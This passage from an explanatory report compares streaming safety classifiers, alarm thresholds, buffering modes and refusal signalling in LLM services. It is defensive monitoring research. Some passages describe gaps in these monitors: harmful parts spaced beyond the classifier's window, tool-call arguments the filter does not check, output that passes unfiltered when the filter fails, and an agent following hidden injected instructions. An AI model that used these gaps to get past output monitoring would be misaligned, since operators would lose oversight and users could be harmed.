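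Kavumba and colleagues see another advantage in future-risk targets, which can be reused across models. Each target is attached to a piece of text, so any model can learn from it, whereas a start-of-harm label marks a particular token, and models divide text into tokens differently. Trained on targets built for Llama 3, a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model reached an output F1 of 81.3, compared with 80.2 for the Llama model of the same size. The advantage is real but may not be decisive, since a developer could also record the start of harm as a position in the text.

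### StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream compared

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream in its strict setting, which treats controversial text as unsafe. For both classifiers, an answer counted as flagged after two unsafe tokens in a row.

| | StreamGuard 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | Qwen3Guard-Stream 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning on time | 92.6% | 89.9% | 91.0% |
| Warning late | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.7% |
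| Harmful answer missed | 4.9% | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Output F1 | 81.9 | 80.4 | 81.0 |
| False alarms on XSTest | 4.5% | 4.6% | 4.9% |

At 8 billion parameters, StreamGuard does better on nearly every measure without raising more false alarms. The whole-text version of Qwen3Guard has an output F1 of 83.6, so StreamGuard closes about half of the gap between judging an answer as it streams and judging it once it is finished.

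The differences are small, however. A lead of 2.7 percentage points on 813 answers is 22 answers. The lead is only about 13 answers over the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, which does better than the larger version. StreamGuard's 3-billion-parameter version has the same output F1 as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream, 81.0, but a higher false alarm rate, 6.0% compared with 4.9%.

StreamGuard's lead in output F1 is also uneven. About half of it comes from one test set, SafeRLHF, where StreamGuard scores 69.2 and Qwen3Guard-Stream 64.6. On HarmBench, Qwen3Guard-Stream is ahead. Repeating a test can also move a score by about as much as the overall lead. Zhao and colleagues report an F1 of 87.5 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream on XSTest, while Kavumba and colleagues got 88.9 when they ran the published model.

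Even a clear win would not prove that forecasting is the better training target, because the two classifiers differ in other ways. StreamGuard starts from Llama 3 and Qwen3Guard-Stream from Qwen3. StreamGuard was also trained on the training portions of WildGuard, Aegis 2.0 and BeaverTails, whose test portions are three of the six output tests. Zhao and colleagues show that test sets disagree about what counts as harmful, so training on a dataset that follows the same rules as the test can raise a classifier's score. Separating these effects would require training the same model on the same answers with each of the four targets, which none of these papers does.

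### What the timing test measures

The 813 answers in the timing test come from Zhao and colleagues. They took harmful answers from public datasets and their own collection, split them into sentences, and had people mark the first sentence where the text became unsafe or controversial. They dropped answers the annotators disagreed on. By their own measure, Qwen3Guard-Stream raised its first flag within the marked sentence in nearly 86% of cases. Kavumba and colleagues also count a flag before that sentence as on time, because a forecast is meant to warn early.

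Kavumba and colleagues report in a footnote that the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the examples. The remaining answers, about 73, begin acceptably and become harmful later, and neither paper reports separate results for them. A classifier could miss all of these and still score 91%, and StreamGuard's lead of 22 answers could come entirely from answers that were harmful from the first sentence.

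The test also contains no harmless answers, so a classifier that stopped every answer at its second token would get a perfect score, with 100% on time and none missed. The timing figures are therefore meaningful only alongside a false alarm rate. For example, the smallest StreamGuard model, a version of Gemma 3 with 0.3 billion parameters, gave 91.3% of its warnings on time, more than the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard-Stream. But its output F1 was only 75.3, and it flagged 11.6% of the harmless answers in XSTest.

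The deadline is also generous, because a warning at the last word of the unsafe sentence counts the same as one at its first word. Kavumba and colleagues chose the end because the labels don't show where in the sentence the harm begins, and such sentences often start with neutral words. This is a reasonable way to score classifiers, but it doesn't measure how much unsafe text a user sees before the warning. At 25 tokens a second, a 30-token sentence takes 1.2 seconds to appear. A user reading along may have read nearly all of it before a warning that counts as on time, and one sentence can be enough to reveal a dangerous ingredient or an address.

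Output from reasoning models is harder to judge. On another 569 examples where the model wrote out its reasoning before the answer, Qwen3Guard-Stream detected the unsafe content within 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Zhao and colleagues call this near real-time detection, but 128 tokens can be about five seconds of text, although many products don't show the reasoning to the user.

The evidence on late turns is mostly anecdotal. Li and colleagues report that their monitor reacts to the word "However" in the poaching answer, but they don't report how often it detects such turns or how often it reacts to the same word in a harmless answer.

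## Deciding when a warning is strong enough to stop the answer

A streaming classifier produces a new score at every token, but the operator can stop an answer only once. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest rule, which is to stop at the first score that crosses a fixed threshold. Under this rule, a single high score ends the answer, even if every later score would have been low.

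Many harmless answers pass easily. *ADTGuard* (2026) shows one with 424 tokens whose score never exceeds 0.0036. The difficult cases are harmless answers that briefly look dangerous.

### How false alarms add up

Suppose a classifier wrongly flags each token of a harmless answer with a probability of p, independently of the other tokens. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^n

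A classifier that wrongly flags one harmless token in 10,000 would stop about 9.5% of harmless 1,000-token answers if a single flag were enough to stop an answer. This figure, 1 − 0.9999^1000, assumes that errors on different tokens are independent.

Real errors are correlated because neighbouring prefixes share almost all their text. A classifier that wrongly flags a passage about poisons at one token will probably wrongly flag it at the next. Suppose 1,000 harmless answers of 1,000 tokens each contain 100 wrongly flagged tokens in total, which is again 0.01%. These flags would stop about 95 answers if they were scattered at random, but only five if they came in runs of 20.

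Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, shows that if each of n checks has an error rate of p, the rate for the whole answer can lie anywhere between p and n × p, here between 0.01% and 10%. The 9.5% figure therefore illustrates how errors can add up but doesn't predict the actual rate. An operator has to count false alarms per answer, because the rate per token says very little about the rate per answer.

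A classifier that checks less often can still interrupt many harmless answers if its threshold is too low. The classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) checks an answer once per sentence. With a threshold of 0.5, chosen to catch harm early, it interrupts 28.5% of harmless answers.

### What a perfect score would allow

Suppose the score is V, the correct future-risk score, and the judge behind it gives only verdicts of 0 or 1. The operator stops an answer when V first reaches a threshold c.

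Take all the answers that the operator stops at one particular prefix, where V has the value v. By the definition of V, a share v of them would have ended harmful, and v is at least c. This holds at every prefix where the operator stops an answer, so it also holds for all stopped answers together:

share of stopped answers that would have ended harmful = average V at the stop ≥ c

At the last token, V equals the verdict, which is 1 for a harmful answer, so V reaches c by the end of every harmful answer.

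These two facts also limit the total number of stops. If a share h of all answers would end harmful, the operator stops at most h/c of all answers, because it stops every harmful one and these make up at least a share c of its stops. With one harmful answer in 1,000 and c = 0.5, the limit is two stops per 1,000 answers, or one harmless answer stopped for each harmful one. With c = 0.05, the limit is 20 stops per 1,000 answers, or 19 harmless answers stopped for each harmful one.

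With a perfect score, raising the threshold c can reduce false alarms and never causes a harmful answer to be missed, but it can delay the stop. In the poaching example, a threshold of 0.05 stops every answer before "However". A threshold of 0.5 stops none until that word, spares most of the harmless answers, and catches the remaining harmful ones later. Full recall therefore overstates the protection, because it also counts answers stopped at the last token, when the user has already received everything.

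### How real scores differ

In practice, a classifier's score can stay low to the end of a harmful answer, so raising the threshold also lowers recall, by an amount that depends on the classifier. Schirmer and colleagues' rule caught nearly all harmful answers when they applied it to Li and colleagues' streaming monitor, on the dataset that had supplied the monitor's training examples. With Llama Guard, on a set of conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful replies, the rule caught fewer than 80% of harmful answers, even at thresholds that allowed many false alarms.

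Allowing fewer false alarms also delayed warnings with a real classifier. *Run One, Get Two* (2026) tested Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 harmful answers that Kavumba and colleagues also used. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, the classifier caught 84.7% of the answers, with a median delay of seven tokens. At 1%, the median delay rose to 17 tokens. At 25 tokens a second, the ten extra tokens take only 0.4 seconds to appear, but half of the delays are longer than the median.

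*ADTGuard* gives an example of a late stop. The generator was writing a list of suggestions for ridiculing someone in friendly-sounding language. The classifier raised its first alarm on a formatting mark, at token 105 of 236. The user had already received four suggestions by then, and stopping there prevented six more.

A classifier can also stop an answer before any harm has appeared. *NExT-Guard* (2026) compared the stopping points of several classifiers with human labels on 300 answers. Qwen3Guard-Stream and Li and colleagues' monitor tended to stop before the first token that people had marked as harmful. The paper attributes these early stops to classifiers reacting to keywords. However, a correct future-risk score would also cross the threshold early if the answer was likely to become harmful. Telling these two explanations apart would require knowing how often the same classifiers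 stop harmless answers with similar openings.

### Requiring more than one flag

Operators can reduce false alarms by requiring more evidence than a single high score. Qwen3Guard-Stream's rule stops an answer only after two flagged tokens in a row. If each token had an independent 0.01% chance of being falsely flagged, this rule would cut the chance of a false alarm over 1,000 tokens from 9.5% to about 0.001% (999 × 0.0001²). If false flags come in runs of 20, the rule prevents no false alarms. Its benefit therefore depends on how many false flags are isolated. It also delays a correct stop by at least one token.

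A stricter rule also lets the operator lower the threshold without causing more false alarms, so a fair comparison has to set the threshold separately for each rule. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) set thresholds this way for runs of 1, 16 and 64 flagged tokens in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, a study of models that get stuck repeating themselves. *Run One, Get Two* reports a median delay of 8.3 tokens for its own classifier at 1% false alarms, about half that of Qwen3Guard-Stream. The paper notes that part of the gap may come from the rules, since its classifier stops at a single flag.

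Li and colleagues' monitor instead counts flags and stops an answer at the k-th flagged token, even if the flags are not consecutive. This suits a classifier that learned to flag content words but not words like "the". In the burglary answer, the flagged words would be "enter", "force", "back", "window" and "dark". With k = 3, the monitor would stop at "back", just before the useful detail. A rule that required three flags in a row would never stop this answer, because "the" and "after" separate the flagged words. The monitor would not stop it with k = 10 either, because the answer has only five flagged words.

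As Li and colleagues raised k, the number of flags needed to stop an answer, from 1 to 10, precision rose from about 0.84 to 0.98. Recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91, so the share of harmful answers missed rose from about 1% to 9%. About 44% of the answers in their dataset are harmful, which implies that the false alarm rate fell from about 15% to 1.5%. Because the count never goes down, a long harmless answer on a sensitive subject can slowly collect enough flags to be stopped.

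Smoothing avoids this by giving older scores less and less weight. With the weights from *AERIC* (30% for the newest score), a single score of 1 raises the running average from zero to 0.3, below a threshold of 0.5. A second raises it to 0.51 and stops the answer. Lower scores have to continue for longer, so it takes four scores of 0.7 in a row to stop the answer, with the average rising to 0.21, 0.36, 0.46 and then 0.53.

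More complex statistical tests don't clearly do better than a single threshold. Schirmer and colleagues compared a single threshold with tests that learn how scores are distributed at each step of an answer. The threshold raised correct alarms earlier on both of their harm datasets, but one of the more complex tests caught more harm in the provoked conversations.

### When harmful answers are rare

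Even a good classifier stops mostly harmless answers when harm is rare, as in the earlier example with 95% recall and a 1% false alarm rate. The table applies those rates to a million answers from three kinds of traffic.

| Harmful answers in the traffic | Harmful answers stopped | Harmless answers stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
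| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, the operator interrupts more than ten harmless answers for each harmful one. For half of the stops to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095%. Such rates seem achievable for a narrow policy. Anthropic's latest classifiers for Claude would have refused 0.05% of production traffic, so their false alarm rate was at most about 0.05%.

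A perfect score would not have this problem, because V already takes into account how rare harm is. At c = 0.5, at least half of the stops would be correct in every row of the table. But a classifier trained on a half-harmful dataset produces scores that fit that dataset. If only the mix of answers changes, an operator can correct the score with odds, the chance of harm divided by the chance of no harm:

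live odds = score odds × (odds of harm in live traffic / odds of harm in training)

A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that an answer is harmful. If half of the training answers were harmful but only one in 1,000 live answers is, the corrected odds are 9 × 1/999, a risk of about 0.9%. The score would have to reach 0.999 for the true risk to be 50%. A threshold that looks extremely high may therefore be about right.

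A second check on flagged content, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, can also help, and *PGuard* (2026) supports one. Suppose the second model confirms 95% of the harmful answers it receives and clears 90% of the harmless ones. In the middle row of the table, about 900 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers would remain, so 47% of the stops would be correct. Recall would fall from 95% to 90%. If both models make the same mistakes, the second check removes fewer false alarms.

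### Setting the threshold on real answers

An operator usually chooses a limit for one type of error and then looks for the threshold that meets it. For false alarms, Schirmer and colleagues describe a method that needs only a set of labelled answers. If a of n harmless answers raise an alarm, the threshold is acceptable when

(a + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ limit

Suppose an operator has 1,000 answers labelled harmless and wants a false alarm rate of at most 1%. The operator picks the threshold that flags as much as possible while raising an alarm on at most nine of those answers. The false alarm rate on new answers then stays within 1% on average, provided they resemble the labelled ones.

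Greater certainty takes more data. By Gao's formula, an operator who wants to be 95% sure that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% needs at least 59 independent harmless cases. A rate of 0.1% requires about 3,000, and even then the operator has to set the threshold at the highest score among them, which may be too high to catch much harm.

A classifier that ranks cases well can still fail at the threshold an operator needs. Gao tested probes on an AI agent that read text containing hidden malicious instructions. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold set for 5% false alarms, it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instructions. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that would stop too much harmless work.

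Thresholds may also stop working as intended when the traffic changes. In Gao's test, two monitors set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% and 20.0% on new cases. In De Negri and colleagues' test, probes set for 5% false alarms stayed below 1% on new kinds of prompts. But for two of the three models, the simpler probes now typically raised their first alarm only after the repetition had begun. An operator who watches only the false alarm rate would see an improvement and miss the delay.

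### A children's product and a customer-service assistant

Li and colleagues recommend a small k for filtering children's content, where missed harm is the greater concern, and a larger k for customer service, where interruptions annoy users. Their results suggest that a small k could interrupt many harmless answers. The table applies the error rates implied by those results to a million answers, of which 1,000 are harmful.

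| | k = 1 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers stopped | 990 | 910 |
| Harmful answers missed | 10 | 90 |
| Harmless answers stopped | about 149,000 | about 15,000 |

Moving from k = 10 to k = 1 catches 80 more harmful answers and interrupts about 134,000 more harmless ones, or nearly 1,700 for each additional harmful answer caught. The classifier may interrupt a smaller share of harmless answers in ordinary traffic, because more than a third of those in the dataset respond to harmful prompts, which are much rarer in ordinary use. Still, a children's product that stops one harmless answer in seven would be close to unusable. Its operator would probably do better to keep a sensitive first classifier and add a second check than to act on every flag.

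The errors also affect different people. In a children's product, a harmful answer that the classifier misses hurts the child, and parents have to deal with it. A false alarm may deny a helpful answer to a child who asks about bullying, puberty or self-harm, and that child may not ask again. A suitable setting would limit missed harm first, say to 1%, and then reduce false alarms as far as that limit allows.

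For a customer-service assistant, it makes more sense to limit false alarms first, say to 0.1%. Most of its answers concern orders, refunds and passwords, so harmful ones are probably rare. A false alarm can stop customers from finishing what they came to do, and the company pays for the extra calls to its staff. A harmful answer that gets through, such as one that reveals another customer's address, may hurt someone outside the conversation. That person gains nothing from fewer interruptions, so an operator who looks only at customer satisfaction will tend to set the threshold too high.

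A single threshold for all kinds of harm therefore suits neither product. *PGuard* has a separate threshold for each category, so the customer-service operator could be strict about personal data and more relaxed about rude language. Qwen3Guard offers a simpler choice between a strict mode and a loose mode, which treats "controversial" text as safe. Neither mode is better in general. In *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the 8-billion-parameter whole-text version had an F1 of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode on prompts from the Aegis test set. On the ToxicChat test set, it scored 68.9 in strict mode and 82.8 in loose mode, because that set's labellers tolerated more.

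## Holding text back until it has been checked

The threshold determines when a classifier raises an alarm, but how much the user has seen by then depends on how the operator delivers the text. A classifier that detects harm only after the generator has written it can still protect the user if the software holds the text back until the check is over.

### Three ways to deliver the same answer

The most cautious method is to wait for the whole answer. The generator finishes the answer, the classifier checks it once, and the user gets either the full text or an error message.

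An operator can also release the answer in checked chunks. The software collects new text in a buffer, a temporary store that the user can't see. When the buffer holds a set amount, say 200 characters, the classifier scores that chunk while the generator produces the next one. If the score stays below the threshold, the software displays the chunk. Otherwise it discards the chunk and ends the answer.

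The fastest method is to show each token as soon as the model generates it, while a classifier checks the text in parallel. If the classifier flags something, the answer stops, but the flagged text is already on the screen.

To compare the three, take a 500-token answer from a generator that writes 50 tokens a second. With four characters to a token, that is 200 characters a second. Each check takes 100 milliseconds. The time that the generator needs to process the prompt is the same in every case, so the figures leave it out. With checked chunks, the delay to the first word is

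delay = chunk size / writing speed + check time = 200/200 + 0.1 = 1.1 seconds

| | Whole answer first | Checked chunks | Shown at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 10.1 seconds | 1.1 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| Last word | 10.1 seconds | 10.1 seconds | 10 seconds |
| Text the user has when the classifier raises an alarm | None | All earlier chunks, but not the flagged one | Everything written so far, including the flagged text |
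| Text available to the classifier | The whole answer | The answer up to the end of the chunk | The answer up to the latest check |

When text is released in checked chunks, most of the extra wait comes in the first second. After that, text arrives as fast as the generator produces it, and 50 tokens a second is much faster than most people read. The application can display each chunk a few words at a time so the text doesn't jump. If the generator paused during each of the ten checks, the last word would come at 11 seconds instead of 10.1.

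With parallel checking, how much harmful text the user receives depends on how late the warning comes. Suppose the classifier checks every 200 characters and flags a harmful passage in the first chunk that contains any of it. If the passage starts at the end of a chunk, the user receives about 20 characters of it, the amount written during the check. If it starts at the beginning of a chunk, the user receives about 220. If the warning comes only after 1,000 characters, the user has already received 250 tokens, which is five seconds of text and half of the answer.

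### What the services do by default

Two large cloud services hold text back unless the developer chooses otherwise. Microsoft's *Content streaming*, a guide to its Azure OpenAI service, describes a default mode that buffers the answer, filters each chunk and releases it only if it passes. In the alternative mode, the Asynchronous Filter, the service sends tokens immediately and runs the filter at the same time. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending text, the distance used in the example above. This guarantee covers only how soon a warning arrives, so there is no warning if the filter fails to recognise a passage as harmful.

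Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies, has the same two options. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default synchronous mode scans one or more chunks before sending them, which adds some delay. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones after the scan finds a problem. AWS says the synchronous mode is more accurate. Since both modes apply the policies the developer configured, the synchronous mode's clearest advantage is that no unscanned text reaches the user.

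NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's toolkit for adding checks to applications, has the opposite default. According to NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration*, the "stream_first" setting is on unless the developer changes it, and it sends each chunk to the user before the check runs. A developer who turns on streaming and accepts the other defaults therefore gets parallel checking, perhaps without thinking about it.

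Microsoft has gradually made its faster, asynchronous mode easier to get. When Microsoft announced the feature, it limited access to "approved, trusted customers" (Microsoft, 2023). Microsoft's *Content filtering*, an older version of the Azure documentation, still lists the mode as a preview that requires approval. In the newer guide, the mode is available to all customers. The guide recommends the buffered mode for uses such as public chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for internal programming tools and creative writing assistants, provided the application can remove text it has already displayed.

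Speed gives developers an obvious reason to switch. AI SDK's *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for a toolkit used to build AI applications, treats Azure's buffered output as a fault because the text arrives "slow and in big chunks". It passes on users' advice to turn on the Asynchronous Filter. The excerpted advice concerns speed, so a developer who follows it may not realise that the filter also changes when the safety check happens.

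### What parallel checking gives up

In an example from Microsoft's guide, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", and the answer streams to the application until a message reports protected material and ends it. The message covers characters 65 to 1,056, counted from the start of the prompt, so the application had already received about 990 characters.

A warning can also arrive after the generator has finished. In another of Microsoft's examples, the last filter results come after the message that marks the end of the answer. An application that stops reading the stream at that message could miss a warning about the final lines.

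Parallel checking also rules out some ways of fixing an answer. Bedrock can mask personal data instead of blocking a whole answer, so the user reads "My name is {NAME} and my email is {EMAIL}". AWS does not support this in asynchronous mode, presumably because software can't mask an address after sending it. Operators who want masking therefore have to accept the delay of synchronous mode.

Masking can cause problems even when the text is held back for a check. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* warns that the diagnostic record, or trace, contains the original names and addresses, so a developer who stores it with ordinary logs keeps the data that the mask was meant to hide. Bedrock also reports the same stop reason for masked and blocked answers, and only the trace shows which happened. An application that treats every such answer as blocked would discard usable ones.

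Late detection can also have legal consequences. Microsoft promises to defend customers against some copyright claims over its models' output, but warns that this promise may not cover text that had already been delivered when the filter flagged it as protected.

### Text that goes out without a check

A buffer protects the user only if the check runs. Microsoft says that if the filtering system is down or can't finish in time, the request completes without filtering and the result includes an error message to that effect. An operator who needs every answer checked has to look for this message before displaying the text. Waiting for the whole answer can also fail to hold back all of the filtered text. When Azure filters an answer that it isn't streaming, it normally returns nothing, but in rare cases it returns part of a long answer.

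Other output may bypass the filter by design. Some models can call tools, for example to send an email or search a database, and they write the arguments for each call as they write any other text. Bedrock's Converse interface for chat applications filters prompts and answers, but AWS lists tool-call arguments among the fields its filters do not evaluate. The body of an email could therefore contain text that the same filter would have blocked in the chat window.

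### How large a chunk should be

Larger chunks give the classifier more context but keep the user waiting longer. NVIDIA publishes three sets of values for NeMo Guardrails. The last column shows when the first words would appear with "stream_first" off, if the model generates 50 tokens a second and the check takes 100 milliseconds.

| Configuration | New tokens per chunk | Earlier tokens included in the check | First words |
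|---|---|---|---|
| Low latency | 50 | 20 | 1.1 seconds |
| Default | 200 | 50 | 4.1 seconds |
| Safety first | 300 | 75 | 6.1 seconds |

NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer*, a blog post on the same toolkit, recommends chunks of 200 to 256 tokens for checks that need context, such as detecting invented facts. Chunks of 128 tokens reduce the delay, but checks may then miss violations that span two chunks.

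NVIDIA describes "stream_first" in two ways that imply different time savings. According to the blog post, tokens go to the user as the generator writes them, but according to the configuration guide, the buffer fills first and the user receives the whole chunk just before the check. If the guide is right, a user with the default chunk size would wait four seconds for the first words, only 0.1 seconds less than if the check came first, and would still see unchecked text. The guide is probably more current, because it marks a setting in the blog post's example as deprecated. Developers would do well to measure the wait for the first words themselves before giving up the earlier check.

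The check time sets a lower limit on chunk size. To keep up, the classifier has to finish one chunk before the generator completes the next, so the smallest workable chunk is

writing speed × check time = 50 × 0.1 = 5 tokens

With chunks of that size, the first words appear after 0.2 seconds. If the chunks are smaller, the checks queue up and the display keeps falling further behind.

Five tokens rarely contain a complete thought, but the classifier can read them together with earlier text. Chunk size determines how often the classifier makes a decision, and an operator can use small chunks while still including a lot of earlier text in each check.

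### Checking one chunk while the generator writes the next

*SentGuard* describes a system of this kind, built by researchers at Fudan University and Shanghai AI Laboratory. It works as follows:

1. The generator writes the first chunk into a hidden buffer.
2. While the generator writes the second chunk, the classifier reads the prompt and the first chunk.
3. If the text passes, the user sees the first chunk. The classifier then reads the prompt and both chunks while the generator writes the third.
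4. If the text fails, the system stops before the newest chunk reaches the screen.

The paper's "sentences" are chunks that end at any comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so they average only about 10 tokens. The software makes no exception for decimals or web addresses, so it would cut "2.5 grams" after the "2.".

Each check takes 36 milliseconds on average. At 50 tokens a second, a 10-token chunk would appear about 0.24 seconds after the generator starts writing (10/50 + 0.036), well below the one second at which a wait starts to break the user's train of thought. To estimate the effect on complete answers, the team replayed test answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Pausing the generator for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Overlapping the checks with the writing adds only 36 milliseconds at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second, because only the last check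 runs after the writing has finished. At 320 tokens a second, the generator writes a chunk slightly faster than the classifier can check it, and the checks add about 0.1 seconds.

These totals come from a formula that uses average values, so they don't show how a live service would behave. The formula gives every chunk the average length, but a comma can end a chunk after one word, which leaves the next check almost no time to finish. Queues and unusually slow checks would add more delay. Even so, the estimate suggests that text can be held back without a noticeable delay if the classifier is fast and the chunks are short.

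### The StreamSafe dataset and SentGuard's accuracy

To train the classifier, the team built StreamSafe from about 8,900 conversations. Some are simulated harmful requests with both safe and unsafe answers, and others come from the public Aegis 2.0 dataset. The team cut the training and validation answers into about 52,600 partial conversations, with extra examples around the first unsafe sentence. Partial answers that end before that sentence count as safe, as in Qwen3Guard-Stream's training. This trains the classifier to recognise harm without forecasting it, which suits a system that checks each chunk before the user sees it.

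The classifier is a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that labels text "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". In the streaming tests, "uncertain" also counts as an alarm. The table averages the published results over StreamSafe and four other test sets. WildGuard and the whole-text Qwen3Guard are built for finished answers, but here they classify the growing answer chunk by chunk.

| Classifier | Harmful answers flagged within two chunks | Harmless answers flagged at any point |
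|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 90.5% | 7.4% |
| WildGuard 7B | 80.1% | 22.3% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, whole-text | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream 8B | 69.6% | 9.3% |

SentGuard has an advantage on StreamSafe because its training data came from the same collection. Excluding StreamSafe, SentGuard flagged 90.7% of harmful answers within two chunks, compared with 77.8% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, and their false alarm rates were 8.1% and 8.5%. Most of the remaining gap comes from WildGuardTest, where SentGuard flagged 88.7% and Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 52.8%. On the other three sets, SentGuard's lead averages about five percentage points.

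At a false alarm rate of 7.4%, the system would interrupt about one harmless answer in 13. Ordinary traffic contains fewer sensitive subjects than these test sets, so the rate in a product may be much lower, but the paper does not test this.

Training on partial answers appears to help. On WildGuardTest, a version of SentGuard trained only on complete answers flagged 61.3% of harmful answers within two chunks, compared with 88.7% for the full version. However, *SentGuard* gives no false alarm rates for this comparison, so some of the gain may come from the full version flagging more answers overall, including harmless ones.

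The headline figure also counts chunks from the start of the answer rather than from the first harmful text. An alarm at the second chunk counts as a success even if nothing harmful appears until the tenth sentence. The paper's figures on saved tokens imply that the first alarm came after roughly 16 to 23 tokens on all five test sets, although the harmful answers averaged from about 90 to 470 tokens, depending on the set. Either most of these answers were harmful almost from the start, or the classifier was responding largely to the request.

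A more useful measure for a system that holds text back would be how often a harmful chunk passes its check and reaches the user. StreamSafe marks the first unsafe sentence, so the team could have measured this directly, but the paper doesn't report it. The results therefore give little information about answers that start responsibly and turn harmful after several chunks.

### Harm that spans several chunks

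A chunk can pass because the text that makes it dangerous is elsewhere in the answer. Suppose an answer names two cleaning products at token 100 and, at token 380, advises the reader to mix them in a closed room. With NeMo Guardrails' default values, the second check covers tokens 151 to 400, so the classifier receives the advice but not the product names, and the advice alone may look harmless. An attacker who knows the window size can ask for an answer with its parts further apart.

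NVIDIA includes the 50 tokens of overlap so that the check can cover a complete sentence when a chunk boundary cuts it in two. To connect the products with the advice, the classifier needs more of the earlier text than this overlap provides. SentGuard includes the prompt and the whole answer so far in every check. A classifier that stores its earlier work can do this without rereading the text.

Memory lets the classifier judge a new chunk in light of earlier ones, but it does not retract text that the user already has. Suppose a harmful passage starts at token 190 and its first ten tokens look innocent. With 200-token chunks, the user receives those ten tokens after the first check, and the second check blocks the rest. The classifier always judges the last words of a chunk without seeing what comes next, but it can see nearly a whole chunk of text after the first words.

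An operator could reduce this weakness by holding back the overlap as well. The software would display tokens 1 to 150 after the first check and tokens 151 to 350 after the second. Except at the end of the answer, the classifier would then check each word together with at least 50 later tokens before the user saw it. The first words would appear no later than before, and 150 tokens are more than most people can read in the four seconds until the next chunk.

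No fixed amount of held-back text is enough for every answer. An answer may open with a complete phishing message, which the classifier allows because lessons about fraud also contain such messages. If a later chunk explains how to send the message to a list of strangers, the classifier can block that advice, but the user already has the message. *SentGuard* acknowledges that its buffer reduces this kind of exposure but doesn't eliminate it. An operator can eliminate it only by holding back the whole answer until it has been checked.

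## Stopping an answer and withdrawing what was shown

Unless an operator holds back the whole answer, some of it may already be on the screen when a classifier flags it. The operator then has to decide what to do with that text and what to show the user in place of the rest.

### Four actions after a flag

Suppose a user asks how to test a home router for weak passwords. The product has displayed 120 words of the answer when a classifier flags it as help with hacking. The software can respond in four ways:

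| Action | What the user has afterwards |
|---|---|
| Stop and leave the text | 120 words that may break off mid-sentence |
| Stop and erase the text | A blank space |
| Replace the text with a notice | A message such as "This answer is unavailable" |
| Have another model answer | A second model's text, after the 120 words or instead of them |

All four end the first generator's answer, but they differ in what happens to the 120 words and in whether a user with a harmless question still gets help. Products can also combine them, for instance by leaving the text and adding a notice underneath.

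### Only the application can clear the screen

The server sends a streamed answer as a series of small messages, and the application on the user's device displays the text from each one. The server can stop sending at any time, but it can't take back a message that has arrived. Only code in the application can remove displayed text, and the server can at most send a signal that triggers this code.

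A company that builds its product on another firm's model receives only the signal to withdraw text, whereas one that runs both the server and the application can also write the code that acts on it. Microsoft therefore tells developers who choose Azure's Asynchronous Filter, which shows text before checking it, to write their own code for removing flagged text. The filter's messages give the character positions that each verdict covers, so an application could remove one passage and keep the rest. However, the positions are imprecise, and because they count from the start of the prompt, the application has to subtract the prompt's length first.

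Another number in the same messages marks how far the filter has checked. An application could use it to show unchecked text in grey, or to disable the copy button until the filter has checked all the text shown.

The application also keeps a copy of the answer in the conversation history, which it sends to the model with each new question. Removing the answer from the screen doesn't remove it from the history, or vice versa. If an application removes a partial answer from the history but leaves it on the screen, the user may ask about "the second step" when that step is no longer in the model's input.

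### What Anthropic's API sends after a stop

As of November 2026, Anthropic's API does not treat a classifier stop as an error. The server returns HTTP status 200, the code for a successful request, and sends text until a classifier flags the answer. A closing message then gives "refusal" as the stop reason, along with the category and explanation.

A web server sends the status code before the content, so a server that is already streaming can't change it to an error code. But Anthropic also uses status 200 when a classifier stops the request before any text appears, which leaves the answer empty. Developers can therefore handle both cases in the same way.

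According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the category can be cyber, biology, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, or a general group for other harms. Both the category and the explanation can be missing. The explanation's wording may change, so software should display it rather than search it for particular words.

The user sees none of this unless the developer displays it. In September 2025, Anthropic supplied no explanation, so developers had to write their own message. They now have a sentence they could show, such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm", but Anthropic still recommends a custom message. For the router question, a useful message would say that an automatic check stopped the answer and that the user can rephrase the request.

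The developer also has to reset the conversation before continuing with the same model. Otherwise the flagged material goes back to the model with the next question and leads to further refusals. Anthropic says developers can remove the turn that triggered the refusal, rephrase it, or clear the whole history. Its sample code clears the whole history, which is simple, but a user who has spent an hour discussing a network problem would lose all of that context because of one flagged question. Removing only the flagged turn would preserve most of it.

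### How Azure signals a filtered answer

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure returns an error when it filters a prompt, but when it filters an answer, it returns a successful response that gives "content_filter" as the reason the answer ended.

| | Anthropic | Azure OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before any text | Status 200, stop reason "refusal", no text | Status 400, an error, when the filter blocks the prompt |
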